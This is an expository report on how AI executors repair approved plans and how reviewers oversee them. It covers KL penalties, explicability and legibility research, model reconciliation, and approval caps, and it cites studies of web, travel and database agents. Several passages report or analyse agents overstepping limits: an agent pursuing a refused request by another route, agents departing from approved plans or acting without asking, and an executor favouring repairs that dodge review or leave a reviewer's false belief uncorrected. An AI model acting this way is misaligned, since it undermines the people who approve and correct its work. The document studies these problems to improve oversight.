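Staying close to a reference policy seems to preserve general abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy given answers. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. When the two methods reached similar skill on the new task, reinforcement learning had left older abilities nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning had damaged them.

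The KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96 per cent of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71 per cent with language models. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, but they stayed close to the original model because they learned from the model's own outputs, which only shifts probability among things the model already does. In the image experiment, supervised training on the correct answers closest to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that closeness matters more than the training method.

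*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. Some models moved further and forgot less. Both studies measured forgetting by average scores on standard tests, which could stay high even if a model lost one behavior that someone depended on.

### Training recipes since 2025

Many recipes for reasoning models have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* argues that the penalty isn't needed because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. It also used a program to check answers instead of a learned reward model, which removes one source of flawed rewards. Its model scored 50 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition, against 30 per cent for a standard recipe, but its list of improvements doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts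 to reproduce that model, lists several other recipes that dropped the penalty and two that kept it. Both groups reported good results.

One direct test favoured removing the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a penalty with a β of 0.001 pulled the policy back towards the reference in the second stage of training, and progress in mathematics stalled. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing the penalty as common practice and reports neither over-optimisation nor instability afterwards. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing it changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point with each of three training methods, raising accuracy with two and lowering it with one.

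*ReToolSQL* (2026) also found that a penalty helped when training a model to write database queries. Without one, the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell from 0.40 to 0.10 in 40 steps, and accuracy soon stopped improving. A small penalty that faded to zero over 80 steps prevented this. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that, when rewards came only at the end of a task, a standard method got worse during training without a KL term. However, that term measured divergence from the policy that had generated the latest samples, so the result supports limiting each step more than it supports staying close to a fixed reference policy.

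Some developers now adjust the penalty to the task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies its strength by domain and finds that a weak penalty, or none, can improve results in mathematics. *SWE-growth* (2026), a recipe for training software agents, keeps a penalty for moving away from a frozen earlier version of the model. Each update also includes examples that earn no reward and serve only to keep the model close to that version.

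A training recipe may include the KL penalty but apply it incorrectly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that one way of estimating KL produces biased updates when developers add it only to the training loss. Models trained this way did worse than those trained with unbiased versions, both on the mathematics used in training and on other tasks. DeepSeek corrected its own KL estimate for a similar reason.

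These results suggest that developers can often drop the penalty when a program checks the answers and other parts of the training method keep it stable. But the results cover only accuracy, variety and stability, not whether the models kept unrewarded habits, such as making a backup, which are the closest equivalent of approved properties.

### From policies to plans

Small changes add up in plan repair too, since ten repairs that each stay within distance 2 of the previous version can end up 20 away from the approved plan. Laidlaw's results are a reason to compare the states that plans lead to as well as their steps.

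KL divergence is hard to apply to a single approved plan. If the reference policy always carries out the six approved steps, every repair has a reference probability of zero and is infinitely far away, so the measure can't rank Fix A against Fix B. The reference policy would have to give some probability to the repairs a reviewer might accept and exactly zero to those she would never accept. Those zeros would amount to a hard condition, which a language model trained on examples can't supply because it gives almost everything some probability.

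Like a limit on plan distance, a KL limit doesn't specify any step that must be kept. Because the divergence is averaged over tasks, it can stay small even if the agent's behaviour changes completely in one kind of task. Suppose one task in 1,000 is a migration, and the reference policy skips the backup in 1 per cent of migrations. An agent that always skips the backup but otherwise behaves like the reference has a divergence of 4.6 nats on migrations and only 0.0046 nats on average. To notice the change, a developer would have to check migrations separately for the backup.

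## Repairs that overseers recognise and understand

Plan distance and KL divergence both compare new behaviour with a fixed reference, such as an approved plan or an earlier policy. A reviewer also compares a repair with what she would expect the executor to do, given her understanding of the situation. If she doesn't know what went wrong, a repair may look strange to her even though it changes little.

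### Explicability

In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015), Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues use "explicability" to mean how easily people can make sense of an agent's plan. In one of their examples, a robot has to darken a room. It could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. Breaking the bulbs may take the least effort if the robot can't move around easily, but it would baffle somebody who doesn't know about this difficulty.

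Their planner looks for the plan π that minimises

cost(π) + α dist(π, π_H),

where π_H is the plan that the observer's own model of the agent would produce, and α says how much her expectations matter. If a reviewer expects exactly the approved plan, the second term is an ordinary plan distance. If she expects something else, the closest repair and the most explicable one can differ.

Zhang and colleagues could not inspect an observer's mental model directly, so they used people's judgements to estimate how well a plan matched it. People labelled each action with the task it seemed to serve, and the plan's score was the share of actions they could label. A program learned to predict these labels and steered the planner towards plans with high scores.

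The researchers tested this with a robot that built towers of blocks. Some blocks were heavy, which the robot could detect but onlookers couldn't, so it sometimes took seemingly pointless extra steps to avoid lifting them. Thirteen people watched videos of a lowest-cost plan and an explicable plan for each of eight problems. They found a purpose for 77.8 per cent of the actions in the lowest-cost plans and 97.3 per cent in the explicable ones. On average, they rated the lowest-cost plans 6.92 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the explicable ones 9.65. The researchers chose problems in which the lowest-cost plan was likely to look odd, so the usual benefit is probably smaller.

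Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, wrote down the observer's model and measured how far a plan was from the nearest plan that model would produce. They used three familiar distances, which compare actions, causal links and visited states. Twenty licensed drivers watched a simulated self-driving car and marked each of its actions as explicable or not. A linear formula of the three distances explained 54 per cent of the variation in their scores, while a more flexible statistical model explained 90 per cent. Plan distances therefore help predict what surprises people, but a linear formula is a poor way to combine them.

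Ten people then judged plans for 13 further problems, and the explicable plans scored higher on every one. Nine people judged a delivery robot on eight problems, and the result was similar. The robot's lowest-cost plans carried drinks and electronic devices on the same tray, while its explicable plans made separate trips.

In one plan, the car moved left three times and then switched on its left indicator. In the explicable version, it switched on the indicator first. Both plans contain the same four actions, so Fox's distance between them is 0, as it is between the approved database plan and the version with the late backup.

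Expectations also differ between people. The 20 drivers split almost evenly on two of eight questions about how the car should behave, and Kulkarni and colleagues left both questions out of the observer's model. Two reviewers of the same database plan may likewise disagree about which repairs are natural.

### A reviewer who thinks S1 has space

Suppose the reviewer of the database migration doesn't know that S1 is full. She knows two routine ways to do the job, the approved plan and the replication in Fix C. In her model, replication costs 3 and every other step costs 1, so both procedures cost 6. She also assumes that nobody overwrites data without a copy.

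Fix A looks wrong to her, because the executor seems to have dropped the backup for no reason. Fix B looks odd but harmless, since it mounts a second store when the first apparently has room. Fix C looks natural, although it is the furthest from the approved plan.

Whether a program ranks the fixes as she does depends on how it defines explicability. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats a plan as explicable if no other plan costs less in the observer's model. The table compares this definition with Fox's distance and with one of Kulkarni's three distances, the share of actions that a repair and the nearest expected plan don't have in common.

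| Repair | Fox's distance from the approved plan | Action distance from the nearest expected plan | Cost in the reviewer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix A | 1 | 0.17 | not a valid plan |
| Fix B | 3 | 0.38 | 7 |
| Fix C | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Ranking the fixes by their cost in her model reverses the order given by Fox's distance. By the action distance, Fix C counts as an expected plan, but Fix A still ranks above Fix B.

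Zhang's score can miss the problem with Fix A. If the reviewer marks the migration as inexplicable because nothing protects the data, Fix A scores 0.8. But if she recognises what each step is for, it scores the maximum of 1, because she can mark only the steps in the plan, and the backup isn't one of them.

A repair that looks natural can also leave a reviewer's false belief uncorrected. After Fix C, the reviewer still thinks S1 has space, and she may approve the next plan on that basis. Kulkarni and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which an agent deceives people by conforming to their wrong expectations.

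### Legibility and predictability

Someone watching an executor may not know its goal, so *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

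Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that observers expect efficient motion. If *C*[ξ] is the cost of a path ξ, such as its length, then

predictability(ξ) = exp(−*C*[ξ]).

For legibility, they calculate how probable each goal *G* looks once the robot has moved from its start *S* to a point *Q*:

*P*(*G* | *S*→*Q*) ∝ *P*(*G*) exp(*V*_G(*S*) − *C*[*S*→*Q*] − *V*_G(*Q*)).

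*P*(*G*) is the probability the observer gave the goal beforehand, and *V*_G(*x*) is the lowest cost of reaching *G* from *x*. A goal looks probable if the path so far would be an efficient way to start towards it. The legibility of the whole path is the average probability of the true goal *G*\*,

legibility(ξ) = ∫ *P*(*G*\* | ξ up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where the weight *f* is larger for earlier moments.

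In the main example, a robot reaches for a green object that stands close to a red one. A straight reach is the most predictable, but at first it could be aimed at either object. A path that bends away from the red object is less direct but lets an observer identify the goal sooner.

An invented example shows the conflict. Suppose the cost is the path's length, both goals are equally likely at the start, and the hand has travelled 3 units. If it has reached straight for the green object, it is 3 units closer to that object and 2 units closer to the red one, so the probability that green is the goal is 73 per cent. If it has taken a bent path that brings it 2.5 units closer to the green object and 0.5 units closer to the red one, that probability is 88 per cent. But if the hand then goes straight to the green object, the bent path is 0.5 units longer overall, which makes it 0.61 times as predictable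 as the straight reach.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested this with 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving point, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm. People who saw the legible paths identified the goal sooner. On a scale of 1 to 7, people rated the predictable paths 0.8 points closer to their expectations on average, but this didn't hold for HERB. Both effects were small. When the researchers asked five other people how they expected HERB to reach, each described a different movement.

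In a second experiment with 320 people, bending the path further made it more legible only up to a point. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderately exaggerated one, and more inclined to think that the robot's goal was neither object.

Researchers don't use the terms "predictable" and "legible" consistently. Zhang and colleagues call a plan predictable if people can easily guess the agent's next task, and they compare this to what Dragan and Srinivasa call legibility. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls behaviour predictable if an observer who has seen it thinks there are few ways the agent might complete its plan.

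A reviewer of a repaired plan usually knows its goal, so legibility matters mainly to people who watch the repair as it happens. If they see only "mount S2" in the log, they can't tell whether the executor is protecting the data or moving it elsewhere. A robot arm may have to bend its path to show its intention, but a database executor can add "because S1 is full" to the log entry.

### Correcting the reviewer's model

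Chakraborti and colleagues formalised such messages as a task they call model reconciliation. The executor keeps its plan and tells the observer enough about the situation for the plan to make sense.

In one example, a robot must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. A person who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive off and put the block down, so tucking in the arm looks like a wasted step. The robot's model contains three facts that the person's model lacks: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. The robot only has to mention the first. With that fact added, its plan is the best one in the person's model too.

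To find such explanations, a program treats a model as a set of statements about the initial state, the goal and the actions. If *H* is the observer's model and *H*′ is her model after the explanation, the program minimises

|*H* △ *H*′|, provided that no plan costs less in *H*′ than the executor's plan.

It may change *H* only in ways that bring *H* closer to the executor's model. Chakraborti and colleagues call the result a minimally complete explanation.

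Suppose the executor chooses Fix B because S1 is full and no new server is available. If the reviewer is told only that S1 is full, she can rule out the approved plan, but in her model Fix C still costs 6 and Fix B costs 7. She would reasonably ask why the executor didn't replicate the data. The smallest complete explanation is therefore that S1 is full and no new server is available.

Now suppose the executor chooses Fix A because its model doesn't require a copy of the data. The smallest explanation is a single statement, "the migration doesn't require a copy". If the reviewer accepts it, Fix A costs 5 and beats every alternative whether or not S1 is full, so the explanation leaves out the disk.

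This is useful if she reads it critically, because it states the assumption that makes Fix A unacceptable. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for the person to correct the robot's model, through discussion, instead of her own. But their program always moves the person's model towards the robot's, so it can't determine which model is wrong. An executor also shouldn't choose the repair that needs the shortest explanation, since that would favour Fix A over Fix B.

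The method assumes that the executor knows the reviewer's model and that the reviewer can work out the best plan from it. Several explanations may also tie for smallest, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value some of them more than others, even when they are equivalent in theory. A minimal explanation can also stop working if the reviewer later learns something that makes another plan look better.

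A follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), tested the idea with a simulated rescue robot in a damaged building. Rubble had blocked some paths, so the robot's map differed from its supervisor's. In one study, 22 people played the robot, and each explained 12 routes by marking changes on a teammate's map. The 12 people who could say as much as they liked mostly reported every difference. The researchers asked the other ten to be brief, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

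In another study, 27 people played the supervisor and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. Most of those who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. People asked much less often when the route was the best one on their own map, but still did so about a third of the time.

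Meeting people's expectations made the routes much longer. Routes that needed no explanation had an average length of 16. The robot's own best routes averaged 5.5, but explaining them took an average of 2.5 facts. A compromise had a length of 8.5 and needed one fact. When an executor can communicate easily, a short explanation may therefore be better than a repair that looks familiar.

### Web agents that replan

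While carrying out a plan, an executor often learns things that the people who wrote or approved it didn't know. Its later plans may then work better while looking less like what a person would have written. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) found signs of this with GPT-5 nano, a small language model, in 104 tasks on live websites.

The model wrote a plan in either natural language or the planning language PDDL, then tried to carry it out. If a step kept failing, the model could write one new plan, either continuing from the last successful step or starting again. The researchers compared the plans with human plans based on expert annotations.

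| | Natural language, before | Natural language, after | PDDL, before | PDDL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps with a perfect match | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Human steps split into several | 29.5% | 33.8% | 22.7% | 19.6% |
| Human steps missing | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Agent steps with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 35.0% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

Agreement with the human plans fell in both formats, but after replanning the agents completed a larger share of their subgoals and succeeded at more tasks.

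Part of the fall may come from the test setup. When the model continued an old plan, it was told to list only the remaining steps, so steps it had already completed could count as missing. This could explain much of the change for PDDL, but it is a less likely explanation for natural language, where the share of missing steps hardly changed and the model instead added or split steps.

A language model judged the matches, and nobody asked people whether the new plans surprised them. The results therefore show that plans can become more workable as they become less like human ones, but not that reviewers would find the new plans harder to follow.

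### Effort and scrutiny

The case for stable plans assumes that reviewers need less effort when a repair stays close to the plan they approved, but none of these studies tests that. Zhang, Kulkarni and Chakraborti varied how well a plan matched people's expectations, not how far it was from a plan they had already accepted. Babli and colleagues point out that no one had tested, in a community of agents, the related argument that stability makes it easier for agents to interact. Their own experiments used software agents, so they don't show whether stability reduces effort for human reviewers.

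Researchers could test the claim about reviewers' effort directly by having people approve a plan, showing them repairs at different distances from it, and recording how long they take and which faults they miss. No such experiment seems to have been published, so the claim is plausible but lacks direct evidence.

If small changes do take less effort to review, that may be partly because people check them less carefully. The rescue study offers some indirect evidence of this, since people asked for fewer explanations when a route matched their expectations. This was sensible in the game, where asking for explanations lost them points and every route was workable. But because every route was workable, the study can't show how often people would approve a familiar-looking route with a serious fault.

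The participants also seemed to fall into two groups, one that often asked for explanations and one that seldom did. Reviewers may therefore differ in how closely they check a repair that looks familiar.

METR's study of software maintainers doesn't fill the gap, because it didn't compare small patches with large ones.

In the database example, the late backup is probably the easiest fault to overlook. The plan with the late backup has the same six steps as the approved plan, so a list of added and removed steps would be empty, whereas the list for Fix A would include the deleted backup. The executor could help the reviewer by showing how each change affects the conditions she relies on. For the late backup, it would report that no copy of the old data exists when the migration starts.

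## Limits on what an executor may fix without asking

A reviewer can't inspect every repair, and an executor that stops at every failure gets little done overnight. The reviewer therefore has to decide in advance which repairs the executor may make alone. Distance from the approved plan can be one criterion, but she will need others.

### Terms of an approval

For the database migration, the reviewer might write:

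- A usable copy of the old data must exist from the start of the migration until the new data have passed the check, and the executor may not drop the check.
- The executor may back up to a different store if that store is encrypted and closed to contractors, and it may notify users by text message instead of e-mail.
- The executor may drop or add at most four steps in total, counted from the approved plan.
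- If no repair meets these terms, the executor must stop and ask.

Fix B, at distance 3, is allowed if S2 is encrypted and closed to contractors. Fix A and the late backup break the first term. Fix C keeps the old data, but its distance of 6 exceeds the cap, so the executor has to ask. A cap alone protects very few properties, as Fix A showed, but it stops large changes that the reviewer didn't think to forbid.

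The EU's directive on public procurement (2014) lets an authority change a running contract without a new tender, whatever the change is worth, if the original documents contain a clear clause that states the change's scope and conditions, and the change does not alter the overall nature of the contract. A reviewer could likewise exempt listed substitutions from the cap. Otherwise, if the e-mail service failed after Fix B, the switch to text messages would bring the distance to 5, and the executor would have to ask the reviewer about a substitution she had already allowed.

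If the executor stops to ask after step 2, the application stays down until the reviewer answers, so she might require it to restart the application first if the migration hasn't begun. She also needs enough information to answer. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent first look for an adequate plan within its existing permissions, then request any expansion of those permissions separately, explaining what it would allow and whether a less intrusive option exists.

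When a person refuses a command, the refusal should also cover other ways of reaching the same outcome. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee described refusing several requests and then watching the agent carry on another way. The interviewee was unsure whether the agent still respected the intended boundary. An executor that has been refused permission to replicate the database with one tool shouldn't try to do it with another.

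A chemistry laboratory has tried this kind of approval. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that measured chemical samples on a real instrument and chose the order of measurements and which ones to repeat. A researcher approved the objective, method, permitted samples and number of measurements once, and the agent then worked within those limits without further approval. At one point it went almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher. Software checks blocked or deferred 12 of its 465 tool calls, eight of them because they duplicated something already under way.

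The arrangement failed when the researcher, about 20 minutes after approving the terms, asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the record without passing through the approval process. The agent ended up using exactly 20 measurements. If an executor has to ask before exceeding its limits, the reviewer needs a proper way to approve the change.

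### Counting from the approved plan

Suppose the cap is 2 and the executor measures each repair from the previous version of the plan. A ten-step plan fails ten times, and each time the executor replaces a different original step. Every repair is within the cap, but after the tenth, none of the approved steps remain. The final plan is at distance 20 from the approved one, with ten steps dropped and ten added.

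If π₀ is the approved plan and π*ₖ* is the plan after *k* repairs, then

*D*(π₀, π*ₖ*) ≤ *D*(π₀, π₁) + *D*(π₁, π₂) + … + *D*(π*ₖ*₋₁, π*ₖ*).

A repaired plan's distance from the approved plan is smaller than the sum of the individual changes when a later repair undoes an earlier one. If space becomes free on S1 before Fix B has started, returning to the original backup changes the current plan by 3 but brings the distance from the approved plan back to 0. Measuring from the approved plan therefore prevents gradual drift and lets the executor undo earlier repairs.

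The procurement directive limits some changes by their combined value and others individually. Small changes that the contract doesn't provide for may total up to 10 per cent of the initial value for services and supplies, or 15 per cent for works. On a €1 million service contract, one increase of €90,000 is within this limit, but a second would exceed it. When unforeseeable circumstances make changes necessary, each change may raise the price by up to 50 per cent of the original value, so two could double it. The directive forbids using a series of changes to get around its rules, but checking for that is harder than adding up the increases.

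Makers of medical devices face a similar question when they modify a product. Under the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), a manufacturer should compare each modified device with the version the agency last cleared, however many smaller changes it has made since. If the combined effect of those changes crosses the threshold, the manufacturer should apply again.

That threshold is whether the changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the direction of a change can matter. Relabelling a single-use device as reusable will probably require a new application, while the opposite change probably won't. Fox's distance doesn't reflect direction, because adding a backup and removing one both score 1.

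Each new approval moves the reference point, which is reasonable if the reviewer has considered the whole current plan. If she has looked only at the latest change, a series of approvals can move the plan as far from the original as a series of unapproved repairs would. The executor should therefore also show her the distance from the first approved plan.

A language model can depart from its plan even when nothing fails. *From Plan to Action* (2026) reports that an agent's initial plan loses influence as a run gets longer. Repeating the plan every five steps made DeepSeek-V3 follow it more closely but made little difference to the other models. The agents also overrode a prescribed order of work when another order suited them better, which could lead to a late backup. A separate program should therefore measure the distance by comparing the approved plan with a log of what the executor actually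 did.

### A price on change

A reviewer could assign a penalty to each change, instead of setting a fixed cap, and let the executor weigh that penalty against the change's benefits. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Gaurav Tewari, November 2026) derives the consequences mathematically. Its numerical tests check the algebra and involve no working agents. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, a venture capital firm that focuses on AI, and discloses that he may hold investments affected by the subject.

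In the model, *n* steps of the plan remain, and *d* is the share of them that are broken or depend on a broken step. The executor's three options have the payoffs

repair: *V* − Δ(*d*) − *c*_R(*d*) − σ *n* δ_R(*d*)

replan: *V* − *c*_P − σ *n* δ_P

abandon: *W*.

*V* is the value of the best new plan, and Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is. *c*_R and *c*_P are the penalties for working out a repair and a new plan. *n*δ_R is the repair's distance from the old plan, *n*δ_P is the new plan's distance from it, and σ is the penalty for each dropped or added step. *W* is the value of giving up, which includes handing the problem to a person.

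Tewari's baseline has 30 steps, with *V* = 40 and *c*_P = 3. If half the plan is damaged, the other formulas in the baseline give these values:

| | Repair | Replan | Abandon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff before the price on change | 40 − 2.83 − 2.61 = 34.56 | 40 − 3 = 37 | 30 |
| Distance from the old plan | 3.75 | 24 | – |
| Payoff | 34.56 − 3.75σ | 37 − 24σ | 30 |

If changes carry no penalty, replanning is worth 2.44 more than repair. Repair changes 20.25 fewer steps, so it is worth more once σ, the penalty per changed step, exceeds 2.44/20.25, or about 0.12. When σ is above about 1.2, even repair is worth less than 30, and the executor should hand the problem over. These numbers illustrate the model and don't come from a real deployment.

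A single failure can affect half a plan. In a 30-step plan where each step depends on the one before, a failure at a random step affects 15.5 steps on average. If the 30 steps instead form three independent chains of ten, the average is 5.5.

The threshold also depends on how much effort planning takes. If making a new plan takes no effort, σ has to exceed 0.27 in the same example for repair to be better than replanning. If there is also no penalty for change, the best policy is to replan after every disturbance, as long as a new plan is worth more than giving up. Tewari concludes that as language models make planning easier, developers who want stable plans will have to penalize changes explicitly.

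The model can't determine which repair an executor should choose. In the database plan, no other step depends on the backup, so its failure damages only one step in six, the least possible. This favours repair, but Fix A would look excellent unless somebody had included the loss of the backup in Δ.

Tewari also considers a review cost with two parts, a fixed amount for any change and a further amount for each changed step. Repairing and replanning both incur the fixed amount, so it cancels out when the executor compares them. If the reviewer has to reread the whole plan after any edit, a small repair saves her nothing, and in the example above replanning still wins by 2.44 however long the rereading takes. Small changes save review effort only if that effort grows with the size of the change, which is still untested. (The fixed amount does count against both options when the alternative is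 to carry on with the damaged plan or abandon it.)

A cap changes this calculation, although Tewari doesn't model one. If repairs within the cap need no review, only replanning incurs the fixed cost. In the example, a review that costs more than 2.44 is enough to make repair the better choice, even with no charge per step. This gives the executor a reason to keep its repairs small, but also to prefer a poor repair that avoids review to a better plan that needs one. The cap therefore needs strict conditions on what every repair must preserve.

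For plans that fail repeatedly, Tewari assumes that each repair makes the plan more awkward to run, and he calls this burden patch debt. If the debt can grow large enough, the best policy is to repair the plan a limited number of times and then make a new one. The assumption doesn't hold for repairs that tidy up the plan, but a reviewer might still want to limit the number of repairs between approvals as well as their total distance.

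### Repairing travel itineraries

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repair and replanning on travel itineraries that a traveller had already accepted. One flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable in each of 500 cases. A valid itinerary still existed in 375 of them. In the other 125, a required hotel was gone, so the correct response was to report the conflict. Another 200 cases, all solvable, combined two or three losses.

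The full replanner used a language model to extract the traveller's requirements and a constraint solver, Z3, to build a new itinerary, with no preference for the old one. IPyHOPPER, which widens a repair only when a narrower one fails, used no language model. The third method, adapted from iTIMO, used a language model to add, replace or delete individual items. Yuan and colleagues ran both language-model methods with three models.

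With a single loss, the results were:

| Method | Overall success | Solvable cases repaired | Correct refusals | Edits | Itinerary kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 96.0% | 100% | 6.6 | 65.4% |
| Replanning, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6% | 90.1% | 68.0% | 6.6 | 65.3% |
| Replanning, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.0% | 88.5% | 98.4% | 6.6 | 65.4% |
| IPyHOPPER | 96.8% | 95.7% | 100% | 1.0 | 92.7% |
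| Item edits, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 100% | 1.0 | 92.6% |
| Item edits, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 84.8% | 100% | 1.0 | 92.3% |
| Item edits, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 67.0% | 73.3% | 48.0% | 1.0 | 92.0% |

The best replanner and IPyHOPPER differed by one repaired case in 500, which is too little to rank them. But replanning changed between six and seven items where IPyHOPPER changed one. The gap was about the same on the 346 cases both repaired, so it doesn't come from one method solving easier cases.

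Replanning did better when several things went wrong together:

| Method | Success | Success with three losses | Edits | Itinerary kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.0% | 46 of 50 | 9.1 | 57.3% |
| Replanning, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.5% | 40 of 50 | 9.1 | 57.0% |
| Replanning, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 84.0% | 40 of 50 | 9.0 | 57.1% |
| IPyHOPPER | 89.0% | 41 of 50 | 2.2 | 86.7% |
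| Item edits, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.0% | 19 of 50 | 2.1 | 86.2% |
| Item edits, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.5% | 32 of 50 | 2.2 | 86.7% |
| Item edits, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 67.0% | 24 of 50 | 2.2 | 86.4% |

The best replanner succeeded in eight more of the 200 cases than IPyHOPPER. Twelve of IPyHOPPER's 22 failures were runs that reached the 300-second limit, so a longer limit might have narrowed the gap. Tewari cites the comparison as support for the view that repair is better up to some threshold of damage and replanning is better beyond it. The results match the model only qualitatively, since he fitted none of its numbers to the data.

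IPyHOPPER's successful repairs averaged one edit for each lost item, in both single and compound cases. This is partly because Yuan and colleagues gave it alternatives only for the items that had become unavailable. The experiment is therefore also a rough test of letting an executor replace only what has failed. That was enough in 95.7 per cent of the solvable single cases and 89.0 per cent of the solvable compound ones. An executor could try this kind of repair first, which typically took IPyHOPPER about two seconds, and ask the traveller before rebuilding the whole trip.

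Under this arrangement, an executor has to recognise when it can't meet the terms. Most configurations recognised all or nearly all of the 125 impossible cases, but one replanner missed 40 of them and one editor missed 65. These cases all involved the same kind of hotel conflict, so a perfect score doesn't show that a program can detect impossibility in general. Yuan and colleagues also point out that failing to find a repair doesn't prove that none exists. An executor that gives up should report whether it has proved that no repair exists or has only failed to find one.

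The paper adds several other caveats. The disruptions were synthetic, and the methods differed in their feedback, search limits and permitted alternatives as well as in how much they could change, so the results don't isolate the effect of repair itself. The groups of compound cases used different itineraries and weren't matched for difficulty. The figures for edits and preservation cover only successful repairs. The losses in a compound case occurred all at once, so the experiment doesn't test drift over a series of repairs. An itinerary counted as valid if it met the recorded requirements, so we don't know whether a traveller would have missed something lost in the one change or welcomed some of the nine.

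### How much to leave to the executor

The best field evidence for giving an executor wide authority comes from NASA's Perseverance rover, whose activities have been scheduled by an onboard planner since October 2023. Operators used to fix start times in advance and leave generous margins. The planner instead reschedules when an activity fails or finishes early, or when the rover wakes up. According to Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, it had carried out 384 plans over 656 Martian days by September 2025, and no anomaly had forced operators to return to the old method. In a talk with the same title, Chien (2026) puts the average at 16 revisions a day, and nobody on Earth could usefully approve each one.

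The planner has wide authority over timing and much less over what the rover does. Scientists and engineers request the activities, and operators specify which ones may move, which are optional, and when an activity must start or be cut off. The planner can add the heating and waking time that the activities need. Developers began work on the planner in 2016 and started formal testing five years later. More than 150 staff took training before it went into use. Few executors get this much preparation. Chien works at the laboratory that built the planner.

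Frequent questions can also make oversight worse. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of those 105, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompts showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to approve a whole plan once instead of every step. The coding agent Devin adds a second review when the code is finished. That works for unreleased code, but it would come too late for an overwritten database.

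The first argument for giving an executor narrow authority is that reviewers don't write down every requirement, such as the need to keep contractors away from the backup. The more the executor may change, the more of these unwritten requirements it can violate. Permissions don't solve this, because an agent can stay within its permitted workspace and still do more than anyone asked, as participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described.

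Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 6,623 complaints about agents from Reddit posts. Of these, 11.5 per cent were about agents departing from an agreed or expected course, such as an approved plan, 4.2 per cent were about agents taking a consequential action without asking, and 1.2 per cent were about agents asking unnecessarily. People post about what upsets them, so these figures don't show that agents fail to ask more often than they ask unnecessarily. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures those users had met most often bore no relation to the ones most common on Reddit. The users considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice, which is a reason not to rely on people to catch a bad repair afterwards.

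Both sides have a point, but they are mostly worried about different repairs. Moving a start time within an agreed window is easy to specify and often easy to reverse, so an executor can reasonably do it many times a day. Overwriting data, giving someone new access or replacing a safeguard calls for either a narrow list of permitted changes or asking first, even if only one step changes. A cap on distance from the approved plan is most useful between these extremes, for repairs that look harmless one at a time but could add up.

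An executor should show the user any fix it makes without asking. *Plover* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that adapt silently as a problem for the people supervising them. Its system for operating computer programs revises only steps that haven't yet run and shows each revision to the user. The researchers repeated 26 tasks that an agent had failed or only partly completed alone, this time with a person steering. Seventeen succeeded completely and six improved, with about two interventions per task. Some might have gone better on a second attempt anyway, and the people steering were experts, but the result suggests that a few well-placed corrections can fix many failed runs.

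A question is less disruptive when the executor asks it before starting work that depends on the answer. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a procedure in which an agent looks for consequential ambiguities before it starts a plan and asks about them before any work that depends on them. An executor migrating the database could check S1 and S2 before it stops the application. If neither store has space, the reviewer can take all night to answer while the old system keeps running. Once the migration has begun to overwrite the data, the most important choice has already been made, and the executor may have only minutes to decide what to do next.
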